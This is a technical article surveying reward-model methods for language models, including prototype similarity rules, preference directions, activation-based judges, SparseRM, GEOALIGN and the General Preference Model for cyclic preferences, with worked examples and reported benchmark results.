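cos(h, p₊) − cos(h, p₋) = p₊ · h − p₋ · h = (p₊ − p₋) · h

This is the usual linear head, r = w · h, with w = p₊ − p₋. In the example, w is (0.4, −0.8), which gives A a score of 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16 and B a score of 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88, as before. The chosen-prototype rule is also a linear head, with w = p₊. Both heads are unusual only in that the developer computes their weights from averages instead of training them.

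If the embeddings have different lengths, the cosine rule divides the linear head's score by the length of the embedding, which can change the ranking. A rule based on squared distance avoids this:

|h − p₋|² − |h − p₊|² = 2(p₊ − p₋) · h + constant

The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison.

Rewards can also be interpreted in terms of distances. *PAL* (2024), a framework for learning from people with different tastes, interprets the difference between two rewards in the Bradley-Terry model as a proxy for the difference between the two responses' distances from an "ideal point" in the embedding space. In this framework, people prefer the closer response.

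*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reimplements PAL. In its version, each user's ideal point is a weighted average of prototypes that all users share, and a response's reward is the inner product of its embedding with that point. PAL learns the prototypes in training, so they represent types of taste and are not averages of labelled responses. Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, −1), and responses A and B have embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). For a user who weights the prototypes 90% and 10%, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.62. For a user who weights them equally, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.70. The first user prefers A and the second prefers B because they weight the same prototypes differently.

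### Why a trained head is a similarity rule

The converse also holds, under some conditions. Suppose developers freeze the language model, set the head's weights to zero, and train the head by gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss. For a pair with difference vector d = h_chosen − h_rejected, one training step is

w ← w + η σ(−w · d) d

where η is a small positive learning rate and σ(−w · d) is the probability that the head currently gives to the wrong response. Both are positive, so each step adds a positive multiple of a difference vector. After any number of steps, the weights are a sum over the training pairs, with a positive coefficient αᵢ for each pair the head has trained on:

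w = Σ αᵢ (h_chosen,i − h_rejected,i)

The score of a new response with embedding h is then

w · h = Σ αᵢ (h · h_chosen,i − h · h_rejected,i)

A trained head scores a response by its similarity to each chosen example minus its similarity to the matching rejected one. Similarity here means the inner product, which equals cosine similarity when embeddings have length one. Razin and colleagues derive the single-step version of this scoring rule and use it to study how reward models generalise.

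A trained head differs from a prototype rule in its coefficients. When the weights are zero, the head gives every pair a probability of one half, so all pairs count equally. If the first step averages over the whole training set, the resulting weights point from the average rejected embedding to the average chosen one. The two-prototype rule is therefore a reward head trained for a single step, except that it also rescales each prototype to length one.

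Later steps give more weight to the pairs that the head still gets wrong. If the head ranks one pair correctly with a gap of 2 and another incorrectly with the same gap, their step sizes are proportional to 0.12 and 0.88, so the misranked pair counts about seven times as much.

This can correct a mistake that averaging makes. Suppose the first entry of an embedding tracks quality and the second tracks length. In one training pair, the chosen response is better and much longer, with a difference vector of (1, 4). In another, it is better but shorter, with a difference vector of (1, −2). The average difference is (1, 1), which gives length the same weight as quality. Scoring with this average gives the second pair a gap of 1 − 2 = −1, so it ranks that pair wrongly.

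Training instead moves the weights towards the direction (1, 0), which ranks both pairs correctly and ignores length. This vector is one-third of the first difference plus two-thirds of the second, so the trained head is still a weighted sum of the examples. It also separates the pairs by the widest margin. Razin and colleagues prove that such a head converges to the widest-margin direction when it can rank every training pair correctly.

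The equivalence is exact only for plain gradient descent with weights that start at zero. If the weights start at random values, the score includes a term that doesn't depend on the examples. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the update to each weight separately, so the resulting weights are no longer exactly a sum of difference vectors.

Training the whole network, as developers usually do, has a bigger effect. The head still accumulates difference vectors, but each one comes from the network as it was at that step. By the end of training, the network gives the same examples different embeddings, so the score is no longer a weighted similarity to the finished model's embeddings of them. Each step also changes the embedding of every new response. Razin and colleagues note that the change in reward then includes extra terms that depend on the network's architecture and are harder to interpret.

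Full training can also change the embeddings themselves. Two solutions to a maths problem might have nearly identical embeddings at first, even though one contains a fatal mistake. Training can move them apart, whereas a prototype built on frozen hidden states is limited to the separation that already exists.

### Which examples to label

Similarity rules are linear heads, so research on labelling data for linear heads applies to them. Common methods select the pairs with the most uncertain score gaps for people to label. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes labels, because a gap can be very uncertain and still clearly positive, in which case the winner is already known. They instead select pairs whose range of plausible gaps includes zero.

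They give an example with d unrelated comparisons, one of which is nearly tied, with a gap of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, choosing by uncertainty alone needs about d/ε² labels, while their method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a gap of 0.1, choosing by uncertainty alone needs roughly 10,000 labels and their method needs roughly 200.

This advice is for heads that developers will train. It is probably wrong for a rule that averages its examples, because the two responses in a near-tie differ little in quality, so most of the difference between their embeddings is unrelated to quality. A few hundred clear-cut pairs should make better prototypes than the same number of close ones.

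Building both prototypes from the same preference pairs also helps. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so much of the prompt's topic cancels out in the difference between the prototypes. If the chosen examples were mostly recipes and the rejected ones mostly legal advice, that difference would partly measure how much a response resembles a recipe.

### Early attempts to train embeddings for similarity

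Some researchers have tried to make similarity more useful by training the embeddings for it. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), Nath, Slack and colleagues at the data company Scale AI applied an idea from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach a specified goal. Earlier work on simulated robots had used the similarity between an agent's current state and its goal to estimate how likely the agent was to reach it. Nath and colleagues treated a good finished response as the goal and each token as a step towards it.

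Nath and colleagues train a reward model with an ordinary reward head on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a contrastive loss. For each preference pair, the contrastive loss pulls together the hidden states of an earlier and a later token from the chosen response. It also pushes apart the hidden states of one token from the chosen response and one from the rejected response. After training, they average the last-token hidden states of all the chosen responses into a prototype. They then use the cosine similarity between any token's hidden state and this prototype to estimate how promising the response is up to that token.

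They tested this on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 258,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For each test problem they took 50 solutions, discarded any in which the similarity fell below zero at any token, and chose the most common answer among the rest. This raised accuracy from 84.8% to 86.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 55.6% to 59.6% on the harder MATH dataset.

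The filter is fairly crude. On MATH it discarded 66% of solutions on average and raised the share of correct ones from 40% to 52%. If those averages held for a typical problem, the filter would discard more than half of the correct solutions and almost three-quarters of the wrong ones. Losing correct solutions does little harm to a majority vote, which only needs the right answer to be the most common, but it would matter more if correct solutions were rare.

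Most of the benefit seems to come from the contrastive training, not from replacing the reward head with a prototype. When Nath and colleagues ranked the same MATH solutions with the new model's reward head and took a majority vote among the top five, accuracy was 59.7%, almost the same as with the similarity filter. A reward model trained without the contrastive loss reached 54.0%.

The reward head and the prototype measured almost the same thing. On partly finished solutions, the correlation between the head's score and the similarity to the prototype was between 0.98 and 0.99. With a multi-layer head, which isn't a linear function of the embedding, the correlation fell to between 0.87 and 0.92. The algebra above implies that a linear head and a prototype should be closely related, but the correlation is probably higher here than in an ordinary reward model because both losses shaped the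 same embeddings.

The choice of examples matters even after this training. Adding incorrect solutions to the prototype made the filter worse. Using more correct ones let it discard more solutions, while about the same share of the remaining solutions were correct. Building the prototype from randomly chosen tokens instead of last tokens lowered accuracy on MATH from 59.6% to 57.3%.

Results on ordinary conversation were more modest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the contrastive loss raised the reward head's pairwise accuracy on HH-RLHF from 68.2% to 70.5%. This shows that the training improves the head, but this comparison doesn't test the prototype.

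To test the prototype itself, Nath and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 20 responses that people had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. They then used similarity to this prototype to choose between possible continuations as Llama 3 wrote its answers. GPT-4 rated these answers more helpful than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples 54.8% of the time, and more complex 60.8% of the time.

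Complexity improved most, which fits how a prototype works. A prototype is an average of its examples, so it keeps the traits they share, whether or not those traits suit the new question. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how a pound differs from an ounce. The answer chosen with the prototype gives the pound in kilograms and the ounce in grams, both to several decimal places, and wrongly describes the pound as a metric unit. Nath and colleagues count this answer as correct and note only that it contains unnecessary detail.

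Another system from 2024 put a weighted vote inside the reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF*, designed Proto-RM to learn from fewer human labels. It keeps several chosen and several rejected prototypes and adds a new one whenever a response is too far from all the existing ones. It replaces each response's embedding with a weighted average of prototypes, giving closer prototypes more weight, and a linear layer then produces the score. Because the layer is linear, its score for the average is the average of its scores for the prototypes:

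w · Σ qₖ pₖ = Σ qₖ (w · pₖ)

Here qₖ is the weight of prototype pₖ. In effect, each prototype has its own learned score, and a new response gets a blend of its neighbours' scores.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that Proto-RM matches and usually beats a standard reward model when both train on 5% to 20% of three preference datasets. The smallest sample has 979 comparisons. During training, however, the algorithm compares a response only with prototypes that carry the same label, so the label helps determine the embedding that the model then uses to predict that label. A new response has no label, so a fair test has to compare it with prototypes of both kinds.

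### SARA and wrong labels

Averaging has an advantage when some labels are wrong. Suppose a fraction e of preference pairs, picked at random, have their labels reversed. The average of the responses labelled chosen then contains a fraction e of rejected responses, and vice versa. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the true averages, the difference between the measured averages is, apart from random variation,

(1 − 2e)(μ₊ − μ₋)

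Wrong labels shrink the difference but don't change its direction, so the ranking stays the same as long as there is enough data to measure that direction. With 20% of labels reversed, the difference is 60% of its true size. With 40% reversed, it is only 20%, and measuring its direction equally well takes about 25 times as many examples as it would with correct labels.

A head trained with the Bradley-Terry loss is more sensitive to labelling errors, because the loss gives more weight to pairs the head ranks incorrectly. If the head has learned to rank most pairs correctly, a pair with a reversed label counts as a serious mistake and gets a large weight. This weighting, which corrected the length error in the earlier example, therefore magnifies the effect of labelling errors.

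Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, make the same criticism of Bradley-Terry training and propose SARA, a method that learns from whole sets of examples instead of pairs. They developed it for simulated robots, so each example is a trajectory, a recording of a robot's positions and actions over 100 time steps. People watched pairs of trajectories and marked which they preferred.

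SARA breaks up the pairs and puts all the preferred trajectories in one set and all the others in a second set. A first network turns each trajectory into a vector. SARA then splits each set at random into two subsets, and a second network turns each subset into a single vector of 16 numbers. This gives two vectors for preferred behaviour, P₁ and P₂, and two for non-preferred behaviour, N₁ and N₂. The contrastive loss for P₁ is

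−ln [a / (a + b₁ + b₂)], where a = e^(cos(P₁, P₂)/0.1) and bⱼ = e^(cos(P₁, Nⱼ)/0.1)

The loss is small when P₁ is close to P₂ and far from N₁ and N₂. The other three vectors have losses of the same form. SARA reshuffles the subsets at every pass through the data, so the networks have to find patterns that hold for most preferred trajectories instead of memorising particular comparisons.

After training, SARA runs the complete preferred set through both networks to get one vector, z₊, which plays the role of a prototype. It runs the non-preferred set through to get z₋. The reward for a robot's trajectory up to time t, with vector z, is

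r = α cos(z, z₊) − β cos(z, z₋)

Setting α and β to 1 gives the two-prototype rule. Rajaram and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0, which gives the chosen-prototype rule. They compared four settings on one dataset and found almost no difference, with scores between 83.9 and 84.7. This is probably because the contrastive loss pushes z₊ and z₋ towards opposite directions. If the two prototypes were exactly opposite, being close to one would be the same as being far from the other. In the worked example above, the prototypes had a similarity of 0.6, so subtracting the second one changed the winner.

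Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on simulated hopping and walking robots and a robot arm in a kitchen. They reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels, computed rewards for a large set of recorded behaviour, and trained a policy on those rewards. They compared SARA with three other methods. The first, Preference Transformer, is a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is a variant that drops the pairs with the largest losses during training, since these are the most likely to have wrong labels. The third, DPPO, trains the policy from preferences without a reward model. The table averages each method's scores over the six main datasets.

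| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | With suspect pairs dropped | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

With few or no wrong labels, SARA and Preference Transformer perform about equally well. When 20% of the labels are wrong, SARA's score barely drops, while Preference Transformer's drops by nearly 10 points. SARA's score drops clearly only at 40%. This roughly matches the calculation for averages, although SARA's networks do more than compute an average.

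The 20% condition is the most relevant, because studies that Rajaram and colleagues cite found that human labellers disagree about 25% of the time. Random reversals only approximate this disagreement, because people are more likely to disagree about close calls than about obvious cases, and a wrong label on a close call does less harm.

SARA's advantage over each of the other methods is statistically significant in a test that treats the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate as separate results. These results aren't fully independent, because each dataset appears four times. Scores for individual datasets also varied a lot between runs. On one hopping dataset with correct labels, SARA averaged 80.5 with a standard deviation of 48, and DPPO did much better, at 108.1.

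SARA's rewards also correlated more strongly with the simulator's own reward, which none of the methods saw in training. On one walking dataset with 20% of labels reversed, the correlation was 0.81 for SARA and 0.11 for Preference Transformer. A stronger correlation didn't always produce a better policy. On the hopping dataset just mentioned, with correct labels, Preference Transformer's policy scored higher than SARA's, even though its correlation was slightly negative and SARA's was 0.55.

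SARA seems to be robust because it learns from sets. Using 16 subsets instead of two, which brings the method closer to comparing individual trajectories, lowered the score on one hopping dataset from 84.7 to 76.8 and made the score much less stable. Rajaram and colleagues also tried comparing individual trajectories and then training a Bradley-Terry reward on the result. With 20% of labels reversed, this scored 64.2 on the same dataset, against 82.9 for SARA. The two methods differ in both how the embeddings are trained and how trajectories are scored, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference matters more.

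A plot of the learned vectors shows more directly how SARA handles bad examples. Some trajectories that people had marked as preferred had low rewards in the simulator, and their vectors were far from z₊. These trajectories had little in common with the other preferred ones, so the contrastive loss didn't pull them toward the others.

All of these experiments used control tasks, and Rajaram and colleagues did not test SARA on language models. They recommend Bradley-Terry models when labels are reliable. Control tasks suit a single prototype unusually well, because each has one standard of success. Good trajectories for a hopping robot all involve moving forward quickly without falling over, so they resemble one another. A good solution to a maths problem and a good letter of condolence have much less in common. A version of SARA for chatbots would probably need a separate preferred set for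 each kind of prompt. For tasks with several standards, Rajaram and colleagues propose something similar, such as separate categories for fast and slow movement, but leave it to future work.

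## Preference directions and pairwise comparison in embedding space

A preference direction is the average difference between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses, so many of the traits that both kinds of response share cancel out. Scaling this direction to length one gives a vector w. The score of a new response with embedding h is the projection of h on w, which is the inner product w · h. Apart from scaling, this is the two-prototype rule, so it is also a linear reward head.

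The direction also gives a margin, an estimate of how much better response A is than response B:

margin = w · (h_A − h_B)

Suppose three training pairs have the differences (3, 2), (1, −2) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0), so w is (1, 0). The second entry averages to zero because it is 2 higher for the chosen response in one pair and 2 higher for the rejected response in another. Two new pairs have the differences (0.5, 4) and (2, 0.5). The responses in the first new pair are about twice as far apart as those in the second, but their margin is only 0.5, while the second pair's margin is 2.

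Subtraction can't remove a trait that regularly accompanies being chosen. If people usually chose the longer response, the direction would partly measure length.

### Labelling how much safer one response is

An ordinary preference pair records which response is better but not by how much. Human annotators can judge the size of the difference, but their time is expensive and they disagree about degrees of harm. *Legend* (AAAI 2025) uses a safety direction to estimate the difference automatically.

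The researchers used a language model that follows instructions but has no safeguards, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset. They had it answer harmful questions from the AdvBench collection, then got harmless answers to the same questions by prompting it with a template such as "I cannot answer that". For each question, they subtracted the hidden state of the harmful answer's last token from that of the harmless answer's last token, and they averaged these differences across questions.

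Next, they took existing datasets in which people had already marked the safer response in each pair, and projected each pair's difference on the safety direction. They sorted the projections into ten equally full bins and gave each pair a margin m, from 0.1 in the lowest bin to 1 in the highest. Finally, they trained reward models on the Bradley-Terry loss with the margin subtracted from the score gap:

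loss = −ln σ(r(safer) − r(less safe) − m)

If a reward model scores the safer response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.34 with a margin of 0.1 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Pairs that differ a lot in safety therefore change the model more during training. A negative projection suggests that the human label is wrong. Pairs with negative projections fall into the lowest bins, so they change the model less.

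*Legend*'s margins raised accuracy at picking the safer response by an average of 2.05 points on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 2.34 points on Safe-RLHF, across four reward models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The HH-RLHF test set has only 662 pairs, so the gain is about 14 more correct pairs per model. An older method, which averages the score gaps of three trained reward models, gave similar gains of 1.89 and 2.62 points. It took 72 to 276 minutes, depending on the size of those models, while *Legend* took 21 to 23 minutes.

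Projecting onto the preference direction seems to matter. Basing the margin on the whole difference between two embeddings instead lowered accuracy on Safe-RLHF by 0.8 to 4.0 points for three of the four reward models. Using the raw projections without bins also lowered accuracy, by at least 1.4 points.

The method's accuracy depends on which model supplies the embeddings. On Safe-RLHF, average accuracy was 61.9% with margins from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 59.5% with margins from the 13-billion-parameter version, and 59.6% without margins. The larger model's margins therefore did not improve accuracy on average. Its projections were closer together, which suggests that it separated harmful from harmless answers less clearly.

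The direction may also measure something narrower than safety. Its harmless examples come from a refusal template, so it probably partly reflects the difference between answering a question and refusing to answer it. The researchers also tested the reward models in best-of-N selection, using them to choose among 32 to 256 responses to each of 100 questions, and GPT-4 compared the chosen responses. Margins usually helped, raising the win rate by 7% to 14%, especially when there were at least 128 responses to choose from. With 32 or 64, the reward model sometimes chose a harmless response unrelated to the question, which the use of refusals as harmless examples would help explain.

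### Steering a judge with a few examples

In *Legend*, the direction only measures hidden states. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, from July 2025, uses averages of internal vectors to change how a model judges. It works on attention heads, the units within each attention layer that separately gather information from earlier tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each labelled example into a question that contains the prompt, the response and a request for a verdict, such as "Does this response meet the criteria?" Another version shows two responses and asks which is better.
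2. Run the examples through the model with their correct verdicts, record each head's output at the last token of the question, and average over the examples. This gives one activation vector per head.
3. Choose which heads to use. Each head has a probability of being included. The method samples sets of heads, inserts their average vectors, and tests the model on labelled validation examples. An algorithm called REINFORCE then raises the probability of heads that appear in successful sets. This takes 600 steps.
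4. To score a new response, ask the same question, overwrite the chosen heads' outputs with the averages, and read off the probability that the model's next word is "Yes".

The averages in step 2 probably represent the task of judging by a particular criterion. They don't describe a typical good response, because they combine examples of good and bad responses.

The researchers tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models that handle both text and images. The table compares it with putting eight labelled examples in the prompt. PreferenceHack is the paper's own benchmark, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote wrong answers to make them longer, more neatly formatted or more positive in tone.

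| Test | Qwen2.5-VL, prompted (%) | Qwen2.5-VL, activations (%) | LLaVA-OneVision, prompted (%) | LLaVA-OneVision, activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 74.6 | 77.2 | 50.7 | 68.8 |
| PreferenceHack, length | 8.7 | 78.4 | 23.2 | 49.2 |
| PreferenceHack, format | 47.4 | 68.3 | 37.5 | 79.9 |
| PreferenceHack, positive tone | 87.3 | 96.7 | 57.2 | 90.1 |

The activation method had more data, with up to 130 examples on RewardBench and 80 on each part of PreferenceHack. It still reached 76.1% on RewardBench with Qwen when given only 12 examples, so the extra examples explain only part of its lead. Fine-tuning Qwen on 130 examples by training a small number of added weights gave 73.6%.

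The paper argues that the method works better for narrow criteria such as safety, which a few examples can define, than for broad ones such as mathematics. The Qwen results don't fit this claim well. Using activations instead of prompting raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 73.0% to 78.9% but lowered it on safety from 80.0% to 78.0%.

The largest gains, on PreferenceHack, are the hardest to interpret because the bias is always in the wrong answer, both in the labelled examples and in the test. A judge could therefore do well on the length test by learning to prefer short answers, which is the opposite bias. A fairer test would include pairs in which the correct answer is the longer one.

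### Many directions and a small trained head

A single direction applies the same trade-off between traits to every prompt. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 256 directions and trains a small network to combine them. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Many of these vectors correspond to recognisable concepts.

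For each preference pair, SparseRM runs the two last-token hidden states through the autoencoder and records which dictionary vectors are active. It keeps the 128 vectors whose activity is most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. On pairs of true and false answers, one of the ten most prominent vectors was active on false statements and another on negation. To score a new response, SparseRM projects its hidden state onto all 256 vectors and feeds the results into the trained network, or head.

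The head is what distinguishes SparseRM from projection on a single direction. If it were linear, with weights aᵢ for the directions dᵢ, the score would be

Σ aᵢ (dᵢ · h) = (Σ aᵢ dᵢ) · h

This is the projection on one combined direction. SparseRM's head has a hidden layer of 512 units, so it can also use combinations of traits. For example, it could count caution in a response's favour only when the request is dangerous.

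Liu and colleagues gave the head several kinds of input from Gemma-2-9B and measured how often it picked the preferred response.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Projections on selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activity of dictionary vectors | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

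Most of the performance seems to come from the head. Replacing the selected directions with random ones lowers performance by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, probably because a few hundred random projections preserve most of the information in a hidden state. Liu and colleagues didn't test a score without the head, such as the total projection on the preferred directions minus the total on the rejected ones, so it isn't known how well responses could be judged from the directions alone. The test pairs also look easy, since the reward models in the *Legend* experiments reached only 54% to 71% on similar safety data.

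The selected directions may help more when a policy produces responses unlike the training data. In a second experiment, Gemma wrote pairs of good and bad answers, a reward model discarded the pairs in which it scored the bad answer higher, and Gemma trained on the rest. Gemma then scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF with SparseRM as the filter and 78.7% with a filter that used full hidden states. The gaps on the other two datasets were 0.9 and 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the autoencoder's directions, but the differences are small, and random directions might have worked as well.

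### Checking whether directions agree

Averaging differences between embeddings works best when the differences point roughly the same way. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) examined this in *GEOALIGN* while training small Qwen3 models with GRPO. Each model wrote 8 responses to each conversational prompt and 16 to each maths problem. A reward model scored the conversational responses, and an automatic check marked the maths responses right or wrong. For each pair of responses that answered the same prompt but received different rewards, the researchers computed the vector from the worse response's embedding to the better one's and scaled it to length one.

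These vectors hardly agreed, with cosine similarities to the average direction spread widely around zero. This is discouraging for a preference direction built from raw hidden states, but it doesn't rule one out. In a space with thousands of dimensions, averaging can recover a weak shared trend even when each difference is nearly at right angles to it. The task in *Legend* was also easier, because its examples contrasted refusals with harmful answers instead of ordinary responses with slightly better ones.

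GEOALIGN passes the vectors through a small network called a projector, which trains briefly on each new batch so that a linear classifier can easily tell a worse-to-better vector from the same vector reversed. After projection, nearly 90% of the vectors had a similarity above 0.8 to the consensus direction, an average weighted towards pairs with larger reward differences. Some of this agreement comes from the training itself, which pushes all worse-to-better vectors towards the same side. The classifier's accuracy on pairs it hadn't trained on is stronger evidence of agreement, with a median above 85% for conversations and 97% for maths.

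The method then looks for responses that don't fit the consensus. Each vector's deviation is 1 minus its cosine similarity to the consensus, and each response's total is the sum of the deviations of all the pairs it belongs to. A few responses have much higher totals than the rest, and GEOALIGN replaces each of them with a copy of another response to the same prompt. Half the time it copies the response with the highest reward among those that fit, and otherwise it picks another at random. GRPO then trains on the altered group, which is still the same size.

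GEOALIGN raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on conversations, as judged by another language model, from 0.835 to 0.889, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.867 to 0.889. The gains in maths were smaller, from 39.8% to 40.4% for the smaller model and from 54.8% to 55.9% for the larger one. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately reversed 5% of the maths rewards, the smaller model scored 38.2% with GEOALIGN and 37.0% without it.

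It's unclear how much of the maths gain comes from directions. When the researchers used each response's average deviation instead of the sum, accuracy fell to 39.5%, slightly below plain GRPO. The sum depends on how many pairs a response belongs to. If 1 of 16 solutions is correct, it belongs to 15 pairs, while each wrong solution belongs to only one. The sum therefore tends to single out the rarest result in a group, whatever its direction. A reversed reward often creates a rare result, which may partly explain why GEOALIGN finds many of the reversed rewards. But GEOALIGN can also replace the only correct solution with a copy of a wrong one. All 16 rewards are then equal, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

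For conversations, almost every response belongs to seven pairs, so the sum and the average should single out nearly the same responses. But the final reward-model score was 0.0848 with the sum and 0.0837 with the average. That difference is larger than the one between GEOALIGN and plain GRPO, which scored 0.0839. Differences this small are therefore probably noise, and the judge's scores are better evidence that the method helps.

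### Preferences that form a cycle

So far, every method has given each response a single score. Some preferences don't allow this. Suppose three readers rank three responses:

| Reader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each reader is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. To match them, a single score r would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible however good the embedding or the network that computes r.

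The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit a cycle in which each of three responses beats the next two-thirds of the time. A two-thirds chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

### A richer embedding can expose more conflict

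Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how cycles interact with the choice of embedding. They measure a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse its loss is than that of a predictor that knows exactly what share of people prefer each response. They prove that it splits into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

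The embedding loss comes from giving the same vector to responses that people tell apart, and the loss of agreement comes from forcing preferences between responses with different vectors into a single ranking.

Suppose an embedding has one entry, which is 1 for A and C and 0 for B. A reward model that uses this embedding gives A and C the same score. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so together they appear to tie with B, and the cycle disappears. The agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. Adding a second entry that separates A from C reduces the embedding loss to zero but reveals the cycle, which raises the agreement cost to 0.057 and leaves the total unchanged.

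In general, as an embedding gains detail, the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. Dong and colleagues found that the two moved in opposite directions on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

If the richer embedding contains everything in the simpler one, a reward head can ignore the extra detail and do as well as before. With unlimited data and a perfectly fitted head, more detail therefore can't raise the lowest achievable total. Any rise in the experiments probably reflects how the heads were fitted. It is more certain that a better embedding can't remove the error that cycles cause. Removing that error requires a different kind of score, or separate scores for people with different tastes.

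### The General Preference Model

A model that reads two responses together can represent a cycle, but it has to run separately on every pair, which means 120 runs for 16 responses. Its verdict can also depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It runs once per response to produce an embedding, then compares embeddings with a simple formula. In its smallest version, each embedding is a vector of length one in a plane, and the score for preferring A to B is

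s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

This formula rotates A's vector a quarter turn anticlockwise and takes its inner product with B's vector. The rotation is a skew-symmetric operator, so swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score. The score is the sine of the angle from A to B, whereas cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle, which is the same in either order.

To represent the three readers' preferences, place the responses evenly around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Then

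s(A, B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87

s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The score s(A, B) is 0.87, and swapping A and B gives s(B, A) = −0.87. The model also multiplies the scores by a positive factor that it computes from the prompt. A factor of 0.8 reduces 0.87 to 0.69, which the logistic function converts to the required probability of two-thirds.

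Larger versions add up the scores from several planes, each multiplied by its own factor. With enough planes, the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences. It includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. If the vectors can have any length and each response has the vector (r, 1), the formula becomes r(A) − r(B). Statisticians use similar mathematics outside AI. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) builds a general model of paired comparisons on skew-symmetric matrices and reports better results than Bradley-Terry in simulations and on real data.

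The circle has a drawback. A response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. A, B and C surround the centre, so no fourth response in the same plane can beat all three. Adding planes makes room for an overall winner in this case, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of planes there is some cycle that leaves no room for one. Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

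s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

In the example, the cyclic part never exceeds 0.8. A fourth response with a reward 2 points above the others would therefore beat each of them at least 77% of the time, while A, B and C would still form a cycle. On RewardBench 2, this combined model did better than both Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model, with a gain of 1.23% for Gemma-2B.

### What the extra flexibility gains in practice

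Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four artificial datasets built to contain cycles. It predicted 100% of preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63%. A single score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry results are about what the theory predicts. The test shows that their model can represent cycles, but not that real preferences contain many of them.

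The model also did better on RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. RewardBench scores each pair of responses separately, and a single pair can't form a cycle, so the gain probably comes from something other than handling cycles, such as the limited range of the scores or the training method.

Results from training a policy were mixed. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but they also wrote longer answers. With 2-billion-parameter preference models and the paper's own training method, the win rate was 48.3% for the General Preference Model and 44.2% for the Bradley-Terry model. After correction for length, the rates were 37.7% and 42.2%, respectively.

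*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) got much better results by changing how the policy uses the scores. GRPO still needs one number per response, so the paper's method, GPRL, compares each response with the rest of its group and averages the scores. It does this separately in each of three planes, rescales the averages so that no plane dominates, and takes their weighted sum. In the cycle above, each response wins once and loses once by the same amount, so all the averages are zero and training doesn't push the policy towards any of them.

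GPRL also monitors the variation in scores during training. If one plane comes to account for most of it, the policy may be exploiting a single trait such as length, so GPRL reduces that plane's weight and limits how far the policy can move from its starting point.

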